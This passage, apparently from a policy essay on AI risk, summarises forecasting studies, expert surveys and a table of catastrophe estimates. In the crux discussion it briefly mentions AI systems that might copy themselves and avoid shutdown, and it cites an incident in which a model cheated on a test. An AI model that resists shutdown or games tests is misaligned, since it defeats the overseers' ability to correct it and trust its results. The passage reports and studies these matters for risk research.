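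METR's reasoning matters more to the choice of policy than its rating. If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it will rise as those abilities grow, and the compute projection is a forecast that they will grow quickly. A government could accept that r is small for today's models and still expect it to be much larger for the systems a race would produce. Better safeguards could change this, and METR's next reviews may provide evidence that they have.

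### Why forecasters disagree

People also disagree about r after reading the same evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, debated and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds most.

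In a study presented in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025, *Risk Analysis*), the median concerned participant initially put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the participants had not simply failed to listen.

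Both the concerned group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute traces the dispute to four questions: how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Better compute data might help a little with the first question and hardly at all with the others.

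The best single question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the groups. It asked whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their views. The concerned group said it would worry less if years passed without one. The Hugging Face attack is a real demonstration of misbehaviour, but cheating on a test is some way from avoiding shutdown, so it probably would not have moved the sceptics all the way to 20%.

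Past accuracy doesn't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Only some of the questions were about AI, though, and Todd's more recent scoring favoured the experts on that subject.

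*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, separates the forecast of AI progress from the forecast of harm. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, first assuming that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, then assuming that it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

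| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So the projection does affect the experts' view of the danger, since their estimates for the longer periods are about five times as high if progress is rapid. But even if rapid progress were certain, the median estimate would be only 10% by 2100. If the worked example used 10% instead of 15%, a halt would need an 80% chance of holding to be better than racing. The comparison is rough because the survey counts deaths from any AI-related cause, including misuse, and leaves out a loss of control that kills fewer people. The experts were also not assuming an all-out race, which would probably raise the risk.

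The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Many forecasters expected the cause to be cyberattacks or mistakes in critical infrastructure. Such an event could change rivals' behaviour and make a halt easier to agree on. Some respondents expected it to lead to protective rules before a much larger disaster could happen.

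*Why They Disagree* (2025) concludes that these disputes are mostly about causes and predictions, based on the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists about AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It covers only people who talk about AI risk in public and does not examine which policy they prefer. Values may matter more when people choose a policy, because they must judge how bad a rival's victory would be.

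Part of that decision depends on what kind of government would win. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. The forecast does not include separate odds for the United States, but it bears on Aschenbrenner's assumption that an American victory would be a victory for democracy.
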